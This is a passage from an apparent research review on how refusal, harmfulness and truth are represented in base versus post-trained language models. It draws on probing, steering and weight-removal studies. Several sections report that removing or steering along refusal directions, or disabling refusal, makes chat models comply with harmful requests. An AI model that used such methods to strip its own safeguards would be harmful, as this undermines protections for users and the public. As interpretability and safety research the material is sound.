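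### Assistant text in the pre-training data

Critics of the 2024 experiment doubted that Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were base models in the usual sense. Qwen's developers wrote in their report on the next version, Qwen2, that they had included instruction data in its pre-training, as they had for earlier Qwen models. They also used Qwen models to generate some of Qwen2's pre-training text. The base version of Qwen 1.5 handled its chat version's template without trouble, so it may have seen something similar in training.

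Google filtered Gemma 2's pre-training data to make harmful output less likely. Such a filter could make the model more likely to refuse, even without adding refusals to the data. If it removes many texts in which someone answers a harmful request, refusals make up a larger share of the remaining replies to such requests.

Older models provide the best evidence against this objection. LLaMA 1's training data predate ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. In a follow-up check, one of the researchers tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public text collection that also predates ChatGPT. Prompted with only the labels "User" and "Assistant", Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. A base model can therefore learn to refuse without ChatGPT transcripts, although transcripts may well explain why newer models' refusals are so polished.

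The developers of OLMo 3 7B released checkpoints from successive stages of training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often these checkpoints refused or added a warning after the researchers had written the opening words of a harmful answer for them. The rate was 33% after the main stage of pre-training, 45% after mid-training and 50% after a stage that taught the model to handle long texts.

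OLMo's developers added instruction data during mid-training, so the rise of 12 percentage points is consistent with contamination. However, mid-training also changed much else, and the model already showed some caution before then. These rates are not comparable with the 48% above, because they include any reply that warns that a request is illegal or unethical.

The late stages of pre-training can also affect refusal after post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two branches of a model, one that finished pre-training on ordinary web text and one that finished on safety-related text. Both then went through matched supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. DPO on preferences from users of the website Chatbot Arena lowered the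 refusal rate on harmful prompts by 9.1 percentage points in the web branch and 6.8 in the safety branch. The difference is small but consistent across three training runs.

### The assistant as a character

A base model might refuse because it predicts what an assistant would say. In a dialogue between a user and an "assistant", the likely reply to a request for help with a crime is a polite refusal, whereas a villain's henchman would probably help. If this explanation is right, the model needs no special mechanism for refusing, only its ability to predict how different characters behave.

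The Pythia check supports this reading. Adding Vicuna's system prompt, which describes an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", raised Pythia's refusal rate on harmful requests from 13% to 100%. The prompt doesn't mention harm or refusal, so Pythia must have associated this kind of assistant with refusing. But many of the refusals were incompetent, and the reported figures cover only harmful requests, so Pythia may have been predicting an assistant that declines nearly everything.

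Evidence also suggests that base models represent something like the assistant's character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, computed a direction in chat models that runs from the average of many role-played characters to each model's default persona. They then added the directions from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the corresponding base models. To see what changed, they had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength.

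Steering toward the assistant made the base models describe supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often, and religious or spiritual purposes less often. The models also described themselves as friendly, kind and helpful more often. Lu and colleagues concluded that the assistant persona comes mainly from helpful human characters already present in the base model. They didn't test whether this steering makes a base model refuse harmful requests, so the link to refusal remains indirect. The link is better established in chat models. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that steering them toward a compliant persona suppresses refusal.

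If the character reading is right, refusals by base models are weak evidence for a dedicated refusal mechanism. They are better evidence that the model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because it has to do so to predict when an assistant would decline. The reading also suggests that refusal is not especially salient in a base model by default, since continuing a novel or a news article rarely requires computing whether an assistant would object.

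### Facts and truth across post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared knowledge, truth and refusal in base models and their post-trained versions. They mainly used the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, along with versions that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning.

To find where a model stores a fact, they used pairs of statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the false statement but replaced one activation, at a single layer $l$ and token $i$, with the corresponding activation from the true one. Then they measured

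$$M_i^l = \log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})},$$

where the probabilities are those of the model's next word when asked whether the statement is true. A high value means that this one activation carries information about the fact. Repeating the replacement for every layer and token, and averaging over many pairs, gives a map of where the facts are.

The maps for the base and chat versions of Llama had correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, which included locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and comparisons between numbers. Mistral gave similar results. These correlations somewhat overstate the similarity, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero and rounded the rest to steps of 0.1 before comparing the maps. Individual locations still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the influential locations were nearly the same in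 both versions, at the tokens for the subject and the object and at the last token.

They also moved activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training apparently leaves the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones that the base model can't use.

To find a truth direction, Du and colleagues took the difference between a model's mean activations on true and false statements. These directions were very similar in the base, intermediate and chat versions of Llama. They then tested whether a probe fitted to the base model's activations would work on the chat model's. Each time, they fitted the probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth. In Llama, the base model's probe was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the chat model's own probe.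 In Mistral, it was between 0.2 points less accurate and 4.7 points more accurate.

The directions transferred for steering, too. Writing $P^-$ for the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ on false statements before steering, and $\tilde P^-$ for the same average afterwards, the effect of steering toward "true" is

$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde P^- - P^-}{1 - P^-}.$$

An effect of 1 means the model becomes certain that false statements are true. Steering from true to false is measured with a similar formula. On all six datasets, the base model's direction had nearly the same effect in the post-trained models as their own directions, with differences of at most 0.04. For example, Llama's chat model correctly labels "The city of Paris is in China" as false, but with either direction added, it answered "TRUE" with a probability of 0.94.

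This is strong evidence that pre-training produces a truth direction and that post-training keeps it, at least for short, unambiguous statements. It is weaker evidence that truth is salient, because Du and colleagues had correct labels and, in their steering prompts, asked the model directly whether each statement was true. The locations involved in recalling facts and comparing numbers also persisted through post-training, so persistence does not distinguish truth from skills.

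### Refusal directions in the same models

Refusal transferred less well from base to post-trained models. In Llama, the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the post-trained versions. Du and colleagues then steered three chat models with refusal directions from their base versions, removing the direction on harmful requests and adding it on harmless ones.

| Chat model | Requests | Refusal rate without steering | With the chat model's direction | With the base model's direction |
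|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful (direction removed) | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless (direction added) | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful (direction removed) | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmless (direction added) | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | Harmful (direction removed) | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | Harmless (direction added) | 3% | 68% | 27% |

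Du and colleagues concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that a direction from a base model has little effect in a chat model. The results for Llama and Gemma support this. Qwen is an exception that they don't mention in their conclusion. Removing the base model's direction cut Qwen's refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as removing the chat model's own direction did. Qwen is also the model most likely to have seen instruction data in pre-training, so its base version may already have behaved partly like an assistant.

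The result for Llama is hard to interpret because the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction reduced that only to 17%. We would not expect a direction that hardly affects refusal in its own model to control refusal in another. Since the base model did not refuse most harmful requests, the difference of means may mainly capture what the requests are about.

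The truth and refusal directions were also extracted differently. For truth, the directions came from the same layer and token in every version of a model. For refusal in Llama, Du and colleagues picked the most effective position for each version, which was the fourth token from the end in the base model and the last token in the chat model. The prompts also used different templates. Both differences could lower the cosine between the refusal directions even if the representation had not changed. Gemma gives a better test because both of its refusal directions came from the last token at the same layer.

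### Reconciling the two results

The 2024 experiment found that refusal directions transfer between base and chat models, while Du and colleagues found that they mostly don't. Most of this apparent conflict arises because the two studies tested different kinds of transfer. The 2024 experiment mainly tested transfer from chat models to base models. Du and colleagues tested transfer from base to chat, and cite the earlier experiment for chat to base without measuring it again. In the one case where the earlier experiment clearly tested transfer from base to chat, with LLaMA 1 and Vicuna, the transfer also failed.

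A difference in method probably contributed. The 2024 researchers tuned how strongly they added a direction, while Du and colleagues always added it at its original length. If the two classes lie closer together in the base model, the direction between them is shorter, and adding it has a weaker effect. Length can't explain the removal results, though, because removing a direction depends only on where it points.

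Removing a base model's refusal direction from its chat version may have little effect on refusal, even if the two models' refusal directions are clearly related. Suppose the chat model's refusal signal lies along one direction, and the base model's direction has a cosine of $c$ with it. Removing the base model's direction leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the signal, which is 75% for a cosine of 0.5 and 91% for a cosine of 0.3. A low cosine matters less when adding the chat model's direction to a base model, since adding a larger multiple of it can compensate.

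The most plausible interpretation is that Gemma 2 9B's base model had a usable mechanism for refusal and that post-training built a stronger one that only partly overlaps with it. Removing the base model's direction from the chat model lowered the refusal rate only from 98% to 87%. The 2024 researchers thought that post-training reinforces the existing mechanism, but if it did nothing more, removing that direction should have disabled refusal.

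The refusal direction may also keep changing during post-training. Du and colleagues took the direction from a version of Llama with only supervised fine-tuning and removed it from the final chat model. Refusals fell from 98% to 36%. This drop was about halfway between the drops from removing the base model's direction and the chat model's own. However, the two post-trained versions come from different developers, so they are not successive stages of one training run.

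### Harmful text in base and chat models

Orgad and colleagues looked at the weights, the model's learned parameters, instead of its activations. They asked whether a model can lose the ability to write harmful answers and keep its other abilities. For each weight $W_{ij}$ they computed

$$I_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}},$$

where $L$ is the negative log-probability of a harmful response. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the response less likely. They then set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. In their main experiments on chat models, this removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights.

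To compare base and chat models, the researchers varied how many weights they removed and measured how harmful the model's answers were when they had written the opening words for it. They also measured its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. If a few weights matter mainly for harmful answers, removing them should make the answers much less harmful with little loss of factual recall.

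Removing weights could reduce harmfulness by 92% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 48% in the base version, with a loss of at most 5 percentage points on TriviaQA. For Mistral-7B, the reductions were 66% in the chat version and 18% in the base version. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B was again unusual. Its harmfulness fell by 94%, close to the 96% in the chat version, and it already refused or gave warnings 48% of the time before any weights were removed.

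The checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B show roughly when the separation appears. The table's last column comes from a harder test, in which Orgad and colleagues also disabled the model's refusals.

| OLMo 3 7B after | Refusals or warnings before removing weights | Harmfulness reduction | Harmfulness reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 33% | 37% | |
| Mid-training | 45% | 46% | |
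| Long-text training | 50% | 70% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46% | 82% | 39% |
| DPO | 79% | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 87% | 99% | 73% |

After supervised fine-tuning, removing the weights mostly worked by making the model refuse more, so much of the effect disappeared once it couldn't refuse. After DPO, removing them largely eliminated the model's ability to write harmful answers, even with refusal disabled. Orgad and colleagues attribute the change to safety training but acknowledge that they can't fully separate it from the effect of additional training in general. For comparison, Mistral's chat version learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, and removing the weights with refusal disabled reduced its harmfulness by only 12%.

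These experiments concern the ability to write harmful text, not the ability to recognize it. In chat models, removing the weights for harmful answers left the ability to detect and explain harm largely intact. Llama and Mistral base models may therefore still represent harmfulness despite their low separation. The low separation suggests that pre-training leaves the ability to write harmful text mixed in with other writing abilities, and that post-training separates it.

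Orgad and colleagues also made a rare comparison with a skill, by trying to remove factual recall from three chat models in the same way. Harmfulness fell roughly in proportion to accuracy on TriviaQA, so they concluded that factual knowledge is less separable than harmful writing. But a harmful answer usually needs facts, and their measure of harmfulness gives higher scores for specific information. Damaging factual recall would therefore lower that score even if the two abilities used mostly different weights.

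### One base model, several refusal directions

If post-training only amplified a refusal direction that was already there, different training methods should end up with similar directions. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested something close to this by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways:

- supervised fine-tuning on example responses;
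- the same, but with written reasoning about whether each request is safe;
- ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

In all three models, each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO produced the most similar directions. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.8 in the middle layers and fell to 0.72 in the late layers. Training with written reasoning consistently produced a more distinct direction.

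Nguyen and colleagues argue that the training method matters, not just the data. Their evidence doesn't isolate the method as well as they suggest, because ORPO needs pairs of responses and so used a different set of about 11,000 prompts, compared with 20,000 for ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison between ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with written reasoning is better controlled, although the reasoning is itself additional data. In either case, the base model did not determine the final direction.

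Behaviour also changed a great deal. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes common jailbreaks, the base version of Llama gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time. This fell to 34.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 6.7% with written reasoning and 1.2% with ORPO. The share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that it refused rose from 6% to 59.6%, 42.8% and 34.4% respectively. Ordinary fine-tuning thus made the model much more likely to refuse but not good at judging when it should, since it refused most of the harmless requests and still answered a third of the harmful ones.

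Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that concepts of harm come from pre-training, because activations in the first layer already influenced refusal in nearly all of the trained models. This evidence is indirect at best, since they measured the influence only after post-training.

### Which traits come from pre-training

Of the traits compared here, truth has the strongest evidence of coming from pre-training. In two model families, a truth direction found in the base model works almost as well in the chat model, for both reading and steering.

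Refusal is partly present in base models, but it depends on the prompt and probably on what the model has learned about how assistants behave. Post-training makes refusal far more frequent and, except in Qwen, which is unusual, gives it a largely different direction. Training on harmless data can still easily weaken refusal, and the outcome depends partly on chance. Cao and colleagues found that runs with the same model and data but different random seeds differed by up to 26 percentage points in how often the model complied with harmful requests.

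The evidence on harmfulness is less direct. Base models refuse harmful requests much more often than harmless ones, so they must represent some difference between the two kinds of request. But refusal rates can't show whether that difference is harm itself or the vocabulary that usually comes with it.

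## Probes for harmful requests in base models

A linear probe on a base model can separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when they use different words. When both kinds of request contain the same alarming words, probes still do clearly better than classifiers that use only the text, but much of that advantage disappears on a second set of prompts. Base models therefore represent something about harm before any safety training, but the evidence that harm stands out among the many other things they represent is much weaker.

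### What word counts can explain

As discussed in the first section, harmful requests tend to contain particular words. This problem is worse in the many test sets that combine harmful requests with ordinary instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy".

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how well vocabulary alone distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained probes on chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, using the activation at the last token of each request. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

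GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless prompts, the probes classified at least 82.7% correctly, so they had relied heavily on how people phrase harmful requests.

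Most of these tests used chat models, but one compared three chat models with their base versions. Wang and colleagues trained the probes on two collections and tested them on AdvBench, a third collection that contains only harmful requests.

| Model | Accuracy on familiar collections, base | Accuracy on AdvBench, base | Accuracy on AdvBench, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2% | 33.1% | 34.2% |
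| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 45.7% | 43.4% |

Post-training made little difference. Every AdvBench request is harmful, so the low figures are detection rates at one fixed threshold and don't mean the probes did worse than guessing. A probe can rank harmful requests above harmless ones and still miss most of the harmful ones if its scores are lower overall on a new dataset. The experiment shows that the threshold did not transfer, but not how well the probes still ranked the requests.

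In the chat models, probes on the first layer were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar collections. A single layer has hardly begun to combine words into a meaning, so this also suggests that the probes rely on vocabulary. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) interprets a similar pattern as a sign that models learn ethical concepts in pre-training. In that paper, simple classifiers were close to guessing on the embedding of the last token, before the first layer, and close to 100% accurate a few layers later. But an embedding only contains information about its own token. The other words of the request reach that position in the early layers, so accuracy would jump even if the classifiers detected only vocabulary.

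High scores are hard to interpret without a text-only baseline. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer network on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed requests and false alarms, was 99% on one collection of prompts but only 83% and 84% on two others. The model was the same each time, so the difference must come from the prompts and their labels.

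### The Python process and the person

XSTest is a set of prompts designed to make vocabulary less useful for telling safe requests from unsafe ones. It contains 250 safe prompts, many of which use alarming words innocently, and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same words to ask for something harmful. One pair is "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

A classifier that counts words gives a prompt the score

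$$s(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ measures how often word $j$ occurs and $w_j$ is the weight learned for it. The word "kill" adds the same amount to both scores. Suppose the training prompts never contained "Python", "process" or "person". The classifier then has no weights for these words and ignores them, so the two prompts get exactly the same score and no threshold can separate them. A model that has read a lot of text about computers, on the other hand, may represent the two kinds of killing quite differently.

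In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest to train logistic-regression probes on four base models. He averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt and used no chat template. To prevent the probes from succeeding by remembering particular words, he sorted the prompts into eight groups, each with one or two types of safe prompt and the unsafe prompts written to match them. He chose the layer and trained the probe on seven groups, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for every group.

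The best text-only classifier tested counted sequences of three to five characters and reached an AUROC of 0.728. A classifier using counts of individual words reached 0.679, and one using prompt length reached 0.508, which is close to guessing. The probes scored 0.878 to 0.931 and beat the best text-only classifier in every group for every model.

| Base model | XSTest: probe | XSTest: margin over text (0.728) | OR-Bench: probe | OR-Bench: margin over text (0.640) |
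|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 |

The XSTest margins are good evidence that base models represent more than the words of a request, but weaker evidence that they represent harm. The text-only classifier starts with no knowledge of English and has to learn which words suggest harm from about 400 prompts. The activations already reflect what words mean, so a probe trained on prompts containing "kill" may recognize "stab" without having been trained on it. Some of the margin could therefore come from the meanings of individual words, even if the model doesn't represent whether the whole request would cause harm. A text classifier built on pretrained word vectors would be a stricter baseline.

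### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The last two columns of the table come from OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much. Tsatsos took 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation classified as safe, and 655 that it classified as toxic. He trained the probes and the text-only classifiers on all of XSTest, then applied them unchanged to these prompts.

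Every score fell, and only Qwen2.5-32B kept its full margin over text. The margin for Llama-3.1-8B shrank to 0.03, within the statistical uncertainty. Three of the four models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and Orgad and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-14B already refuses or gives a warning about half the time. Some of what these probes detect may therefore come from assistant transcripts in the pre-training data.

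The probes did much better at separating the same toxic prompts from ordinary harmless ones, with AUROCs of 0.944 to 0.998 against 500 Alpaca instructions. A researcher who tested only this contrast would have concluded that base models represent harmfulness almost perfectly.

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes evidently respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in OR-Bench's labels, since its moderation is also fallible.

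Thresholds again transferred poorly between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. Wang and colleagues observed the same kind of failure.

In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report better transfer in chat models. Without retraining, their probes for harmful requests reached an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886 on prompts from an unseen source, compared with 0.607 for a word-count classifier transferred in the same way. Vocabulary therefore does not fully explain the transfer, at least after post-training.

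### The safety direction after further training

Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models derived from it. For each base model, he tested the developer's own chat model and a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples produced with its larger model R1.

Probes trained on the base models also worked well on the chat models. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. On XSTest, probes trained and tested on the chat models scored 0.016 to 0.052 higher than probes trained and tested on the base models. Post-training thus made the distinction between harmful and harmless requests somewhat easier to detect, but most of it was already present in the base models.

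This happened even though the safety direction, the difference between the average activations for unsafe and safe prompts, had rotated. It turned by 30° to 35° in the distilled models and by 17° to 34° in the chat models. A rotation of this size costs less than one might expect. If the scores of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and $d'$ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations, then

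$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For two round clouds of points, a probe that is off by an angle $\theta$ keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the distance. The distilled Llama model's own probe scored 0.930, and its safety direction had turned by 35°, so the base model's probe should have scored about 0.886. It scored 0.897. In all four distilled models the base probe kept more of the separation than the angle predicts, probably because some of the rotation was in directions to which the probe is blind.

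The result most relevant to salience comes from a control in which Tsatsos computed 38 other directions in the same way, using labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of the labels came from the 35 possible ways to divide the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three recorded whether a prompt was longer than the median, whether it opened with "How", and whether any word after the first had a capital letter.

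In the distilled models, the safety direction rotated about as much as these controls. It rotated slightly more than all 35 group divisions in three of the model families and slightly less in the fourth, by a difference in cosine of about 0.01. The direction for length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. By this measure, harmfulness did not have an especially stable place in the model. If pre-training had given it one, we might expect its direction to rotate less than the direction for an arbitrary property of the prompts.

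The control is only weak evidence against salience, because a prominent concept could rotate along with everything else. But it does show why good transfer is not evidence that a concept is salient. In the toy example from the first section, concept A dominated the activations and concept B was easy to overlook. Rotating all the activations by 30° would leave probes for both concepts nearly as accurate as before, and a method without labels would still find A. Good transfer shows that later training did not erase a distinction, but to judge whether the distinction is salient, we need to know whether a learner would have found it without Tsatsos's 450 correct labels.

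Directions found during pre-training can also affect the behavior of the later chat model. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took a toxicity direction from a 7-billion-parameter base model halfway through pre-training and used it to steer the finished chat model, which then wrote toxic text about half as often, with little loss of fluency. They also needed labeled examples to find the direction, so the same reservation applies.

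### When the distinction appears in pre-training

A concept that a model learns very early might be more salient than one it learns late. Qian and colleagues fitted probes to 360 checkpoints of one base model and found that the probes could detect toxicity, truthfulness and other properties early in pre-training, after which accuracy only fluctuated. Without a text-only baseline, though, we can't tell whether the model had learned to represent toxicity or just toxic words.

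*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) separated the two for a closely related concept, moral wrongness. Reblitz-Richardson probed 37 early checkpoints of the base model OLMo-2 1B on pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two. In some pairs the changed word is itself morally loaded, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted". In others the words are mild and the moral difference depends on context, as when a judge accepts a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner. He also tested sentiment and grammar.

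| Contrast | Accuracy of a word-count classifier | Step at which the probe reached 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Morality that depends on context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The order in which the properties became readable exactly matches how well word counts separate them. Most of morality's lead over grammar disappears once the moral contrast depends less on vocabulary, so the first and last rows alone don't show that models learn morality long before grammar. The remaining lead may be noise, because the step at which the context-dependent probe reached 70% varied from 4,000 to 7,000 with the random split of the data.

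This result is the closest these studies come to comparing a safety-related concept with a skill, and it shows no clear advantage for the moral concept. The comparison is limited because the model is small and spotting a misplaced word is a simple skill. Both probes may also have stopped at 77% because the method averages the activations over the whole sentence.

Reblitz-Richardson also found good evidence that the model represents more than moral vocabulary. In the finished model, he trained a probe on three kinds of context-dependent pair and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of its changed words with the other three. The probe was 84.8% accurate, compared with 59.8% for a word-count classifier. The early checkpoints reached nearly the same accuracy by about step 9,000, after roughly 19 billion of the finished model's 2.2 trillion training tokens.

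Larger base models also show signs of moral structure. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined five categories of moral language in seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and could separate every category in every model. However, it counted a category as separable at an AUROC of only 0.55, so the result establishes that the structure exists but gives little evidence of how prominent it is.

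How easily a probe can read such concepts depends partly on the training text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares versions of the base model OLMo-1B trained with and without posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language. With the posts included, more of the model's attention heads (components that move information between tokens) represented toxicity clearly enough for a probe to detect it accurately. Filtering harmful text out of the pre-training data might therefore make harmfulness less salient.

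### How many labels a probe needs

The most useful measurement for the alignment hope would be a curve showing how well a harmfulness probe works in a base model as the number of labels grows. These studies provide only a few points on such a curve, most of them from easy contrasts.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) trained probes on 100 labeled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts. The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.982 over 12 models, most of them with about one billion parameters. This average combines base models, chat models and chat models with their refusal mechanism removed. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the probes caught about 80% of harmful ones. For a contrast this broad, 100 examples per class appears to be enough, and fewer might be too.

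The direction they find is not unique, though. Taking the maximum activation over the tokens of the request gave a direction 73° away from the one at the last token of the chat template, in the same layer of the same models. This resembles what Zhao and colleagues found at their two positions in chat models. With a hundred labels, a learner may find one of several directions that separate the examples, depending on which token activations it is trained on.

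*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) used far fewer labels. It trained probes for 55 kinds of harm on two chat models, using just 10 harmful prompts and 10 Alpaca prompts for each kind, and reports high scores throughout. But harmful prompts are easier to tell apart by vocabulary from Alpaca prompts than from other comparison sets, and holding out a tenth of the 20 prompts leaves only about two for testing.

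Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, show what a proper curve would look like, although for different concepts. They trained probes to detect spam in Gemma-2-9B, a base model, and dishonesty in a Llama chat model, with between 1 and 150 positive examples. For spam, they kept only the emails that the model classified correctly when prompted. This matters for comparisons with skills because it removes cases in which the probe fails only because the model can't classify the email.

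With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding many negative ones raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average in both tasks. With 50 or more positive examples, adding negative ones hardly helped. Larger models usually needed fewer positive examples, which mildly supports the hope that concepts become easier to elicit as models improve. Running the same experiment on harmful requests, incorrect sums and faulty code in one base model would compare safety traits with skills much more directly than any single AUROC does.

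The choice of examples may matter more than their number. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five chat models, two of them modified to refuse less, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The probes' AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on new prompts with a similarly broad contrast. It fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs of requests in which both requests covered the same topic, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as deploying malware and analyzing it after an attack. At thresholds set on the original data, the probes flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests in these pairs, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

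When Schwarz trained probes on labeled pairs of this kind, they recovered the missing distinction in all three models he tested, so the activations did contain it. The broad labels were correct too, but they also fitted a simpler distinction between dangerous and everyday topics, and the probes trained on them mostly learned that one. In these models, then, the topic of a request was more salient than whether it asked for something harmful. If the labels came from a weak supervisor that also confused topic with harmfulness, a learner would be even less likely to learn harmfulness.

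## Probes for truth compared with probes for arithmetic, code and facts

Linear probes can separate simple true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even in base models, while probes for correct arithmetic or working code usually score lower. A model needs some skill, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers, to distinguish true statements from false ones, so a truth probe on arithmetic statements is also an arithmetic probe. Much of the gap in scores could reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than truth being more salient than skills.

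### Building a truth probe

In one way, truth is easier to probe than harmfulness, because true and false statements can use the same words. A typical dataset contains hundreds or thousands of short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", with city and country names appearing in both true and false ones. Researchers usually probe the activation at the last token, which is the full stop.

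Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, review early work on truth probes. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network as a probe on several subjects and found that it also worked on a new one. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) repeated the experiment and found that accuracy fell by roughly 20% when they negated the statements. Marks and Tegmark (2024) showed that the probe can be linear, and that even a difference of means works. The Llama-2 models they used were base models.

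The choice of layer matters a great deal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the layer with the highest ratio of variance between the true and false classes to variance within them, which was layer 12 in the base model Llama-3.1-8B. This ratio is a closer measure of salience than probe accuracy because it compares the effect of truth on the activations with everything else that makes them vary. In the older base model Llama-2-7B, the ratio had a clear peak for only one topic, Spanish vocabulary, and the classes were barely separated for the others. By this measure, truth is not prominent in every base model.

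Bao and colleagues also checked that the distinction their probes found came from the model rather than the probes. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe all reached an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 after the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones. The distinction therefore depends on pre-training. However, a random network may also preserve very little information about a statement's words, so this control can't replace a text-only baseline.

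*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) provides that baseline for the datasets of Marks and Tegmark. Its classifiers saw only words and short strings of characters. They were 46% accurate on statements about cities, 53% on companies and 65% on Spanish vocabulary, where guessing gives about 50%. High probe scores on these datasets therefore can't come from wording alone. They could on statements that one number is larger than another, where the text classifier was 99% accurate.

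### Why truth probes fail on negation

Bürger and colleagues (2024), who worked mainly with chat models, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. In their account, the activation for a statement is roughly

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ works the same way for both kinds of statement, but the effect of $t_P$ reverses when the statement contains "not".

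A difference of means computed only on affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, the true and false classes instead differ along $t_G - t_P$. The probe's separation between them is then proportional to

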